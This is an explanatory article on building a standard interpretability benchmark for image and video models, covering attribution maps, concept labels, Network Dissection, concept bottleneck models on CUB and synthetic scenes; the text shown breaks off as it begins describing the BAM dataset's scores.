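# Building a standard interpretability benchmark for image and video models

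## What interpretability methods produce and what a benchmark must check

An interpretability method produces a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model gave an output, or of what some part of the model does. For models that take images or video, the account may be a heatmap over a photograph, a word attached to one unit of the network, or a short list of connections that carry out a behaviour. Engineers use these accounts to find out whether a model has learned to rely on the wrong cue. The EU's AI Act also sets transparency requirements for high-risk systems.

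A benchmark is a fixed collection of data, models and scoring rules that different groups can use to test their methods and compare results. Image classification has long had ImageNet, with about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, but interpretability has no equivalent. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of metrics, most of which suit only one kind of task, and reports no consensus on which to use. Existing software toolkits mostly score heatmaps.

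### How image and video models turn pixels into activations

A classifier that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds takes a photograph of a goldfinch in a wood and outputs "landbird". The steps between the photograph and the label depend on the classifier's architecture.

A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture. At each position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it, and the resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. The next layer slides its own filters over those channels. The numbers in the channels are the network's activations. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, turns a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 2,048 channels of 7 × 7 numbers. The classifier averages each channel and takes a weighted sum of the averages to get the landbird score.

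*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which instead cuts the picture into square patches. At 16 × 16 pixels per patch, the goldfinch photograph becomes 196 patches. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. It also puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. Each layer uses attention to exchange information among all the vectors and also processes each vector separately. The classifier uses only the class token from the last layer.

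Each layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby positions, so a late channel of a ResNet still lines up roughly with the image. In a vision transformer, attention can combine information from all patches starting at the first layer, and the position vectors start training with no information about the two-dimensional layout. A late patch vector may therefore hold information from anywhere in the image. Anyone who draws a heatmap from late patch vectors assumes that each one holds little information from other patches.

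Video transformers use patches that extend through time. In *VideoMAE*, Tong, Song and colleagues (2022) use blocks of 16 × 16 pixels across two frames, so a clip of 16 frames at 224 × 224 pixels gives 1,568 vectors. They also sample only every second or fourth frame of the original video. When they sample every fourth frame, each vector spans eight original frames, and an explanation at the level of vectors cannot locate an event more precisely than that.

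The same architecture can learn quite different things under different training:

- Supervised models learn from class labels, such as ImageNet's.
- CLIP pairs an image encoder with a text encoder, and training pulls each picture towards its own caption and away from other captions. It can classify the goldfinch by comparing the photograph with phrases such as "a landbird".
- DINOv2 learns from pictures alone. The network has to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself when the two receive different crops of the same picture.
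- VideoMAE hides 90 to 95% of the blocks in a clip and learns to rebuild the missing pixels. It hides the same positions in every frame, since otherwise the network could often copy the answer from a neighbouring frame.
- V-JEPA 2, from Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, also hides parts of a clip but predicts how a slowly updated copy of its encoder represents them, not their pixels. That lets it ignore unpredictable detail such as the exact position of each blade of grass. Its training data include over a million hours of video.

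Only the supervised model outputs a class score to explain. For DINOv2, VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2, an investigator must either add a classifier, which then becomes part of what the explanation describes, or explain the internal activations directly. On Something-Something v2, a dataset of 174 motion-centred actions, Tong and colleagues report 75.4% accuracy for VideoMAE after retraining the whole network on the task. Assran and colleagues report 77.3% for V-JEPA 2 using a frozen encoder with a four-layer classifier on top, so a heatmap for V-JEPA 2 on this dataset partly reflects the four added layers.

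Not everything inside a video model concerns motion. A quarter of the sampling weight in V-JEPA 2's training goes to ImageNet photographs, each of which the training code repeats as 16 identical frames.

### The outputs to compare

An attribution map gives each pixel, region or frame a score for how much it mattered to an output. Gradient methods compute how much the landbird score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The plain version is noisy, so SmoothGrad averages it over copies of the picture with added noise, and Integrated Gradients averages it along a path from a blank image $x'$ to the photograph $x$:

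$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $f$ is the landbird score and $i$ runs over pixels. Class-activation methods work on the channels of a late layer instead. Grad-CAM, the best known, weights each channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part. This gives a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Occlusion covers one region at a time. LIME switches many regions on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP averages a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions.

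These families measure somewhat different things. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained classifiers with a penalty that pulls plain gradient maps towards the object in the picture. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps also moved towards the object, while Occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps moved less and did so less consistently.

The remaining outputs concern concepts and parts of the network. A concept is a property a person can recognise, such as "yellow" or "webbed feet". A feature is a direction in the model's activations, which may or may not match a concept. To get a concept vector for webbed feet, an investigator collects pictures with and without them, fits a linear classifier to the model's activations on those pictures, and takes the direction that separates the two sets. The TCAV method then measures how the landbird score changes when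 the activations move slightly in that direction.

Other methods start from the model's own units and look for the concept afterwards. They run a probe dataset (labelled pictures or clips) through the network, note what makes a unit respond, and attach a label. Network Dissection picks the label from a fixed list, while MILAN writes a short description. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network meant to separate them. It rewrites the activations as a few active units, or latents, from a large dictionary, and these latents also need labels.

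A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, a 2024 post written with Neel Nanda, Joseph found a single attention head in a vision transformer where replacing the class token's activations changed the prediction from "tabby cat" to "Border collie". This shows that the head matters on that example, but a circuit is a stronger claim. Joseph left finding the full circuit, and testing whether the head does the same on other pictures, as open problems. A year later, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) still counted extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models as unsolved.

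A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. It first predicts named concepts from the picture and then computes the class from those predictions.

For the goldfinch photograph, the outputs might look like this (the entries are invented):

| Output | Content for the goldfinch photograph | A way for it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | High scores on the wing and breast, low scores on the trees | The landbird score hardly moves when someone replaces the bird |
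| Concept vector | A step towards "webbed feet" lowers the landbird score | The vector tracks water, because webbed feet mostly appear near it |
| Unit label | Channel 212: "yellow plumage" | The channel responds just as strongly to lemons |
| SAE latent | Latent 4051 is active on six wing patches, label "wing" | The latent stays silent on the wings of a crow |
| Circuit | Three attention heads carry information from the wing to the class token | The output changes when only those heads keep working normally |
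| Concept bottleneck | "Conical bill" 0.88, "webbed feet" 0.02, therefore landbird | The "conical bill" score rises with the number of trees |

The right-hand column differs in every row, so no single test covers all six rows. A benchmark can score Grad-CAM and Occlusion on the same scale fairly directly, since both return a map. Comparing a map with a circuit requires a task that both can help with, such as predicting the classifier's output after a given edit to the picture.

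### Faithfulness and human alignment

The faithfulness of an explanation is easy to confuse with its human alignment. Faithfulness is how well the explanation reflects what the model computes. Human alignment, which much of the literature calls plausibility, is how well it matches the concepts or regions that people mark. *EvalAttAI* (2023) describes the usual way to score human alignment for maps, which is to count the important pixels inside a region a person has drawn around the object. It also warns that a map can look reasonable and still misrepresent the features the model uses.

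*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds have a water background, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way to classify the birds reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

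That gap suggests that the classifier relies on the background, though 56 pictures are also few to learn from. A more direct check is to change only the background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does this by swapping land for water behind the bird while keeping the bird's pixels, position, size and edges fixed. The replacement is a real background from the same split of the data, which avoids blacked-out or blurred areas that were absent from the training data.

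If the goldfinch's label flips to "waterbird" after such a background swap, the classifier relied on the trees for its original output, and a correct attribution map highlights the trees and misses the bird. This map scores close to zero when compared with an outline of the bird. A map that highlights the goldfinch scores very well but is false, and it would wrongly reassure a developer. Wan and colleagues list overlap with object masks under fidelity, their word for faithfulness, alongside tests that delete pixels. This is a mistake for a classifier like this one, because the mask shows where the bird is and contains no information about the model.

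*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (2021) compared models trained on Waterbirds with several corrections. The model whose maps best matched the bird had the worst accuracy on pictures with the usual backgrounds reversed. Across all the models in the study, map quality explained about 8% of the variance in that accuracy.

The experiments by Dembinsky and colleagues are newer and better controlled. They put small images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that correlated with the correct label: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then tried to train classifiers not to rely on the shortcut, and tested them with the shortcut assigned at random. Training objectives that act on the attribution map raised the share of attribution inside the object by up to 14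 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but had a smaller effect on the maps.

An explanation can score high on faithfulness even when the model is using the wrong evidence. Before any correction, the maps in these experiments could be highly faithful because they pointed at the planted square, which the model was wrongly relying on.

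### What a benchmark has to fix

An interpretability benchmark needs data, models, a ground truth, a task, a score and controls. A small test of attribution maps on Waterbirds illustrates each one.

The data are photographs with swappable backgrounds and an outline of each bird. The models are particular trained networks with public weights, since a map is right or wrong only about a particular network. The ground truth is the answer against which the explanation is scored, and it is known independently of the method under test. Here it has to come from two swaps, one that changes the background behind the same bird and one that changes the bird in front of the same background. The outline cannot serve as the ground truth. The task is to say, for each picture, which swap affected the output more. The score is the share of pictures on which the map gives the right answer.

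Controls are deliberately uninformative entries that a valid score must rank low, such as a random map, a map from an untrained network, or a fixed blob in the middle of the frame. The blob is a useful control because photographers tend to centre their subject. Controls also show the chance level, which is the score obtainable without understanding anything. If half the pictures depend on the background, a coin toss gets 50% on the task above. If the score measures how much of the map falls inside the bird's outline, chance depends on the bird's size. For example, when a goldfinch covers a fifth of the picture, about a fifth of a random map falls inside its outline.

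The choice of models can affect whether a benchmark distinguishes between methods. Wan and colleagues ran twelve class-activation methods on CUB, the set of bird photographs from which Waterbirds takes its birds. Grad-CAM, HiResCAM, XGradCAM and ShapleyCAM got identical values for conciseness, faithfulness under pixel deletion, and stability. This is probably because the network averages its last channels and applies one linear layer, which makes the gradient the same at every position in a channel and reduces several of these methods' formulas to the same map. If so, a benchmark with only such networks would score the four methods equally and could not show which works best on other networks. No method was best overall in the comparison. FinerCAM gave the most concise maps but also the least stable.

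A benchmark must also separate scores for models from scores for methods. A score $s(f, e)$ depends on both the model $f$ and the interpretability method $e$. To find out which method to trust, a researcher can hold $f$ fixed and vary $e$, as Wan and colleagues do with their twelve maps. Finding out which classifier attends to birds requires holding $e$ fixed and varying $f$, which assumes that the method is equally accurate on every classifier.

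That assumption can fail. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) measured how strongly various models react to noise on the object compared with noise on its surroundings, and found large differences between them. But the average overlap between Grad-CAM maps and the object was similar across these models. A reader who saw only the overlap scores would conclude that the models rely on objects to about the same degree. The noise test may be the misleading one, but the study's interpretation, that the maps give an incomplete picture, seems more likely.

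Concept bottleneck models make the separation harder, because the explanation is part of the network and nobody can vary one without the other. Wan and colleagues scored six of them by setting the most influential concepts to zero and recording the drop in the model's confidence. The drop ranged from 0.0000 for LaBo to 0.8445 for VLG-CBM. The score does not show whether a small drop means that the named concepts do not drive the output or that the model spreads its decision over so many concepts that removing a few has little effect.

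### Why vision has no ready vocabulary

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that attribution methods help identify where to look in an image but do not reveal what in that region drives the decision. Even in a faithful map, a bright patch on the goldfinch's wing could reflect the wing's colour, texture or shape. Concept vectors, unit labels and SAE latents are supposed to identify which feature matters, which requires describing it in words.

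A language model has a dictionary of roughly 50,000 text tokens, and researchers can translate its internal states into them. Joseph points out that vision has no such standard dictionary. For example, a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", which are all correct at different levels of detail. ImageNet's 1,000 classes serve as a makeshift dictionary, but they fit badly. When Joseph forces every patch of a picture into one of these classes, the middle of a green apple is labelled "bagel", and children in one photograph are labelled "abaya".

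For a benchmark, this is a problem with ground truth. If an SAE latent responds to the goldfinch patch and a method labels it "wing", an answer key that contains "yellow" marks the method wrong and one that contains "wing" marks it right, even though the evidence is the same. Images of yellow things without wings and of wings that are not yellow would settle which label is right. More pictures of goldfinches would not, because yellow and wing occur together in all of them. The answer key also has to state whether "bird" counts as correct, partly correct or too vague when the best answer is "goldfinch".

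The first of the post's two proposals is to use patch-level labels. ImageNet labels a picture of a man eating a burrito "burrito", though the picture also contains the man, his shirt and the cutlery. Rob Graham, a contributor to the Prisma toolkit that the post introduces, had already used the segmentation model SAM to make a mask for every object in ImageNet pictures. With these masks, an investigator can tell that a unit responds to the shirt and not the burrito. They help less with the goldfinch, because a mask around the whole bird fits "yellow", "wing" and "bird" equally well.

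The second request is an open dataset of very simple visual reasoning tasks, about as hard as adding two apples to two apples. The existing choice was CLEVR, a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, but Joseph suspected that CLIP might be bad at it. That would matter because finding the circuit behind a behaviour requires a model that reliably shows the behaviour.

One commenter on the post doubted that better labels would be enough. The commenter argued that image models, especially those that generate images rather than classify them, rely heavily on structure people have no words for, and that researchers who look only for nameable features will dismiss the rest as noise. If that is right, a benchmark made of concept labels will undercount what a method finds, and it needs some tests that work without names, such as predicting how an edit changes the output. Another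 commenter argued that researchers should show that methods of this kind solve some present-day problem better than the alternatives, at least in a test bed, and that they had almost never done so for mechanistic methods.

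## Human labels as ground truth

The most direct way to get ground truth is to ask people which concepts a picture contains and where they are. An interpretability method then scores well if its output matches their labels. This score measures human alignment, and how much it also reveals about the model depends on what the method is meant to show and how good the labels are.

### Naming a unit with Network Dissection

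Researchers who wanted to know what a unit responds to used to look at the pictures that activated it most and describe what they saw. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) replaced this with a calculation. Its probe dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections of annotated pictures and has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels come with a pixel-exact outline, but scene and texture labels apply to the whole picture. A program assigned the colour names. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

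The calculation handles one unit (here, one channel of a convolutional network) at a time:

1. Run every Broden picture through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the picture and keep the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this region with the labelled region for each of 1,197 concepts.
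5. Give the unit the best-matching concept as its label, provided the match exceeds 0.04.

The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU). If $M_k(x)$ is the region of picture $x$ where unit $k$ is active and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, the concept covers 500, and the two share 200. The union is 400 + 500 − 200 = 700 pixels, so the IoU is 200/700 = 0.29. Half of the active pixels overlap the concept, but the score is below one half because IoU also counts the 300 concept pixels where the unit is inactive. The pixel counts are totals over all pictures with labels of the relevant category, so a few good examples are not enough to give a unit a label.

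*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that Bau and colleagues set the 0.04 cut-off very low without explaining it, and that even their best examples only reach an IoU of 0.30. Scores are low partly because each unit is active on only about 0.5% of positions. A concept that covers a share $p$ of all pixels, with $p$ above 0.5%, therefore cannot score much more than $0.005/p$. The 11 colours together cover every pixel, so each covers about 9% on average, and a perfect detector for an average colour would score only about 0.055. A unit that was active at random positions would score below 0.005 on any concept. The cut-off is therefore at least eight times the chance level for a single concept, though picking the best of 1,197 concepts raises that level somewhat. The main problem is that 0.04 is nearly perfect for a common colour but poor for a small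 object. A benchmark could fix this by dividing each score by the highest one possible for that concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units get labels but leaves the ranking of networks the same.

Network Dissection also checked its automatic labels with human raters. Raters saw 15 pictures with a unit's most active patches highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. The test covered only units for which raters had already agreed with a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, largely because Broden has few words for simple colours and textures. For example, one unit that a person had described as "horizontal lines" got the automatic label "crosswalk".

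As a control, Bau and colleagues mixed the 256 channels of that last layer with a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since the next layer can undo it and produce the same outputs, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that the labels reflect something real about the original channels. It also means that two networks with identical outputs can get very different scores, so the score measures how a network arranges its information and not what its output depends on. A unit labelled "lamp" may respond to lamps without affecting the classifier's decision. Finding out requires removing the unit and checking whether the classifier gets worse at scenes with lamps, which Network Dissection does not do.

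### How the probe dataset changes the answer

Bau and colleagues noted that a unit scores poorly if Broden lacks its concept, and the extended version of their paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), repeats that the results depend on the vocabulary. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured this effect by explaining one scene classifier twice, first with the ADE20k part of Broden and then with the Pascal part.

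Of 123 units that they labelled with both ADE20k and Pascal, 60 got very different labels. Unit 239 was "pool table" according to ADE20k and "horse" according to Pascal. The label from one dataset usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which suggests that most of these units weren't responding to both concepts. Explanations of whole classes also changed with the dataset. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "hockey arena" included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink", while with Pascal they were "plaything" and "road".

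Concept vectors were no more stable. For 32 concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector on each dataset and compared the directions. The average cosine similarity was 0.078, where 1 means the same direction and 0 unrelated directions. Yet the vectors separated pictures with and without the concept fairly well. They suspect the mix of pictures is the cause. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Many directions can separate the same two sets of pictures, and which one the fitting procedure finds depends on what else is in them. A benchmark therefore cannot treat a concept vector from one dataset as the correct answer for another. It has to fix the probe dataset, and preferably use two and report how often the labels agree. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data.

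Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that Broden's concepts are typically harder to learn than the scene classes they are supposed to explain. If a classifier recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, "bathtub" should be at least as easy to learn as "bathroom". They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on the activations of a standard network and scored them with normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above pictures without it and which corrects for how common the concept is. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. The five most important concepts for "bathroom" (toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door) were all harder to learn than the class.

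This casts doubt on explanations that use such concepts, because a network can hardly base its decision on something it cannot detect. But a concept can also look hard to learn because its labels are bad. The gap was widest on CUB, the bird photo dataset from the previous section, where the median was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species, and CUB's labels have serious problems.

### Comparing attribution maps with marked regions

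An attribution map highlights parts of an image without naming a concept, so its ground truth is a region of the image. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) collects eight classification datasets with such regions. People marked the relevant regions in the datasets for gender, natural and urban scenes, lung nodules (marked by radiologists), pancreatic tumours, and prohibited items in luggage X-rays. The datasets for pets, actions and objects use an outline of the foreground object as a stand-in for human marking. *Saliency-Bench* scores alignment with these regions using intersection over union (IoU) and the Pointing Game, which checks whether the map's highest point falls inside the region. It scores faithfulness separately with an insertion test, which adds pixels to a blank image from highest to lowest rank in the map and records how quickly the classifier's confidence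 rises.

The two kinds of score can rank methods in opposite orders. On the gender photographs, Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.13 with the human marks and an insertion score of 0.70, while guided backpropagation, a gradient method, had an IoU of 0.35 and an insertion score of 0.40. A leaderboard based on human marks would therefore have a different winner from one based on insertion. This does not prove that Grad-CAM was more faithful, because the insertion test has its own problems, which a later section covers. The disagreement is milder across the datasets. Zhang and colleagues report positive correlations between IoU and insertion for every method they checked, from 0.3 for Integrated Gradients to 0.7 for Grad-CAM, as one would expect if most of their classifiers use the object most of the time.

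Agreement with a marked region is therefore reasonable evidence of a map's faithfulness when there is independent evidence that the model uses that region. That independent evidence matters a good deal for the tumour scans in Saliency-Bench because the scans with and without tumours come from different sources. Zhang and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to recognise the source. A correct map would then not highlight the tumour, just as a correct map does not highlight the bird when a Waterbirds classifier relies on the background.

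The overlap scores also need controls. On the photographs of cats and dogs, RISE, a method that covers random parts of the picture, had the best IoU, at 0.31. Its maps marked 99.9% of the animal's pixels, but only 31% of the pixels they marked were on the animal. A large fixed blob in the middle of the frame might score as well, and the published comparison does not include one.

### Checking the concepts that a classifier reports

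CUB has become the usual test for concept bottleneck models because it has labels for both species and visible attributes. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, labeled with the positions of 15 body parts and with 312 attributes such as "curved beak".

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, used these annotations to score post-hoc bottleneck models. Such a model starts from an ordinary trained network, fits a concept vector for each attribute from examples, measures how far a picture's activations point along each vector, and predicts the species from those measurements with a single linear layer. Aysel and colleagues proposed three metrics:

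- Global importance takes the weights that link one concept to all 200 species and computes their cosine similarity with the annotated values for the same species.
- Concept existence takes the concepts that contributed most to one prediction and reports what share of them the annotations list as present. If three of the top five concepts for a goldfinch are present, the score is 0.6.
- Concept location draws a heatmap for each of the top concepts and checks whether it contains the annotated centre of the body part. CUB has no outlines for individual concepts, which rules out IoU.

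In many cases, even the most important concepts were absent from the image. When they were present, the heatmap often covered the whole bird or highlighted the wrong part. Aysel and colleagues attribute some of this to concepts that naturally occur together, since a vector fitted on birds with yellow wings also picks up whatever else those birds share.

The metrics have weaknesses that a shared benchmark would need to fix. The existence metric ranks concepts by the size of their contribution, so a concept can rank highly because its absence is useful evidence. For example, the absence of webbed feet can be good evidence for a landbird, but a model that correctly used it would lose points. The location metric can reward a heatmap that is too broad, because one that covers the whole bird contains the centre of every part. Limiting the heatmap's area would help, but a low location score would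 not necessarily mean that the heatmap is wrong. If the "wing" vector responds to the whole bird, a heatmap of the whole bird is faithful and the vector is mislabelled.

### How good CUB's labels are

All of these scores depend on the annotations being right. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are right and found two sets of labels with different faults.

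For the original labels, a single crowd worker annotated each photograph and rated how certain each label was. Some of these labels are plainly wrong, such as tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the head. Most research on bottleneck models uses a processed version that Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020. It keeps 112 attributes and takes a majority vote within each species, so every photograph of a species gets the same labels. If most goldfinches in the collection are yellow males, a brownish female is labeled yellow too.

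The workers' labels and the species labels agree on about 82% of photograph–concept pairs, or about 84% when only the workers' most confident labels are counted. In about two thirds of the conflicts, the worker saw an attribute that the species label lists as absent. The species labels also make concept accuracy easy to inflate, since a model that recognises the species can predict all 112 attributes without examining any of them. The bottleneck models in the audit reach about 95% concept accuracy on the species labels, while a model that exactly reproduced the workers' labels would reach about 82%.

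To test how much the concepts reveal about the species, Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, without using the photographs themselves. The best classifier, a small neural network, identified the species 37.5% of the time, while guessing would give 0.5%. The table compares this result with two kinds of bottleneck model. An ordinary concept bottleneck model (CBM) has only the score it shows the user for each concept, while a concept embedding model (CEM) also keeps an internal vector for each concept.

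| Model | Training labels | Species accuracy | Accuracy recoverable from the concept scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Per species | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| CEM | Per species | 76.9% | 69.7% |
| CBM | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| CEM | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% |
| Classifier on the workers' labels | Per photograph | 37.5% | (does not apply) |

Part of the accuracy above 37.5% comes from information that bypasses the concept scores. With labels per photograph, a classifier given only the CEM's concept scores is 15 points less accurate than the CEM itself. Most of the missing information is in the CEM's internal vectors, so a user who reads the scores does not see it.

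The rest of the information about species is in the concept scores themselves. Saralajew and colleagues tested where it comes from by training models that compute each score from a small patch of the photograph. A classifier could recover the species from the scores 72% of the time when a standard network computed them from the whole photograph, but only 43% of the time with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, 32% with 17 × 17 and 16% with 9 × 9. Most of the information about species therefore came from outside the patch, although very small patches also made the concepts harder to detect. Training the 33-pixel model on species and concepts together raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, so the scores matched their named concepts less closely.

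Small patches did not ensure that a score used the right part of the bird. For models trained on species labels, the score for a head concept peaked close to the head 80% of the time, but the score for a body concept peaked close to the body only 18% of the time. The head identifies the species, and under these labels the species determines every attribute. For models trained on labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts. In another test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to. The CEM's score for that concept, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by only 0.034 on average, while the species it predicted changed in 19% of cases.

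A model that detected the attributes more accurately than the workers did could score above 37.5% using only the attributes. One worker labelled each photograph, and every error removes information that the real attributes contain. The labels also record only whether an attribute is present, while a model might detect how curved a beak is. For the same reason, a model could exceed 82% agreement with the species labels. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band. They place their most restricted model inside the band, but the band is rather wide, since that model scored 43% with one set of labels and 25% with the other. The figure does show that 70% accuracy on CUB needs an explanation before anyone credits it to the concepts. A benchmark that includes bottleneck models should publish the same figure for its own labels, next to each model's species accuracy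 and the accuracy recoverable from its concept scores.

### Labels with known errors, and cheaper labels

Since the noise in CUB is unknown, a bad result could come from either the model or the labels. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) counted 123 papers on bottleneck models since 2020, 72 of which used CUB. As an alternative, they built two generators. One draws cartoon robots of two types with nine binary body parts, and the researcher sets the rule that links body parts to type. The other draws Sudoku boards with handwritten digits. It has 27 concepts, one for whether each row, column or block is correct, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true.

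The generators let a researcher add label errors or remove labels in known amounts while keeping everything else fixed. Small errors add up in the Sudoku task. If a model misjudges each concept independently 1% of the time, it will reject $1 - 0.99^{27}$, or about 24%, of valid boards. Skirzyński and colleagues also score models by how useful they are to people. They measure how far a model outperforms an ordinary classifier after a person corrects some of its concepts, and how much checking the model saves. Neither score measures faithfulness. The known rule connects the concepts to the label, but a trained network may reach the same answer in a different way.

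A cheaper option for real photographs is to treat the class labels of existing datasets as concepts. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this with six image classification datasets to test seven ways of splitting CLIP and DINOv2 activations into latents. It uses sparse probing, which selects the one or five latents that best distinguish a class and measures how well those latents alone identify its pictures. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect latent and equals the class's share of the pictures for a random one.

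On CLIP, six of the seven methods scored between 0.42 and 0.52 with one latent. The seventh, iSAE, scored 0.24 with one latent but 0.50 with five, so it appears to spread a class over several latents rather than lose it. A benchmark that reported only the one-latent score would have been misleading about iSAE.

Sparse probing needs no new annotation and works on any dataset with class labels, but those labels are coarse. Choi and colleagues' own method, ConSDL, splits a broad "beer bottle" latent into separate ones for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses, and scoring against a "beer bottle" label doesn't measure that distinction. A latent can also score well by responding to something that often appears with the class, such as the water around waterbirds. Distinguishing a response to the bird from a response to the water requires pictures that differ in only one attribute.

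### Concepts without names

Everything so far requires a word for each concept, so it is open to the objection, raised in the comments on Joseph's post, that image models rely on structure people have no words for. The commenter called these useful but unnamed concepts "frobnoloids" and expected more of them in images than in text, because people have never divided up the visual world as thoroughly as they have language. On this view, a model could do badly on a concept benchmark because its features are better than ours.

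One reply is to enlarge the vocabulary. Joseph largely agreed with the commenter, but pointed out that specialists such as wine tasters and make-up artists coin words for things that others don't notice. The human check in Network Dissection suggests that a larger vocabulary would partly help. In the first layer, people had acceptable descriptions for many units that Broden's labels failed to describe, so the words existed but were missing from the dataset. But for 39 of the 96 units in that layer, and 62 of the 256 in the last one, raters did not accept the human description either. Those units might respond to an unnamed concept, a mixture of several ordinary ones, or nothing coherent, and we cannot tell which from labels.

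A benchmark could also restrict itself to classifiers. The commenter conceded that these are an easier case, because people chose the classes and familiar features tend to go with them. This restriction would exclude models such as DINOv2, which learns without labels or captions. Joseph thinks such models may be harder to interpret than CLIP for that reason. The problem might also remain for classifiers. Bottleneck models identify far more species correctly on CUB than the named attributes seem to support, and some of this extra accuracy could come from legitimate visual evidence that no attribute describes, such as the exact proportions of a head.

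Most unnamed features could be accidents of the method that found them. Researchers can test this without naming the features by training the method again from a different random start and checking whether the same features return. Choi and colleagues found that they often do not. In their largest CLIP dictionaries, which have about 12,000 latents, roughly 4,000 latents of a standard SAE reappeared across runs, compared with 9,000 for ConSDL. On artificial data where they knew the true features, methods whose latents reappeared more reliably also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90. A method could still make the same mistake on every run, so a feature that reappears is more likely to be real, but not certain to be. People can also judge whether a feature marks the same thing in different pictures without naming it.

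The objection seems right that a label-based score leaves out features with no matching label, though nobody has measured how much this omits. A benchmark that uses such a score should therefore list these features separately and not count them as failures, so that it doesn't penalise a method for gaps in the label vocabulary.

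## Synthetic scenes with known contents

People have to label photographs after the fact, and many of the things in them tend to appear together. Synthetic scenes avoid both problems. A program that draws a bird records exactly where the beak is, can put that beak on any species, and can draw the same bird again without it. Clean removal is probably the biggest gain, because erasing a beak from a photograph leaves an artificial patch, and a classifier may react to the patch rather than to the missing beak. Generated edits of natural images reduce this problem but give less control. Rendered videos of moving balls offer the same kind of control over motion that drawn birds offer over body parts.

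Even when we know what is in a scene, we still have to find out what a model uses. The designs below differ mainly in how they do this.

### Objects pasted on scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them onto scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. The resulting dataset, BAM, has 1,000 pictures for each pairing of 10 objects with 10 scenes. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Nobody knows how much the dog matters to either network in absolute terms, but it should matter more to the object classifier.

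Yang and Kim checked this. Without the pasted objects, the scene classifier's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%, while the object classifier's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance. With a plain grey background instead of the scene, the object classifier kept its accuracy and the scene classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

BAM has three scores for attribution maps:

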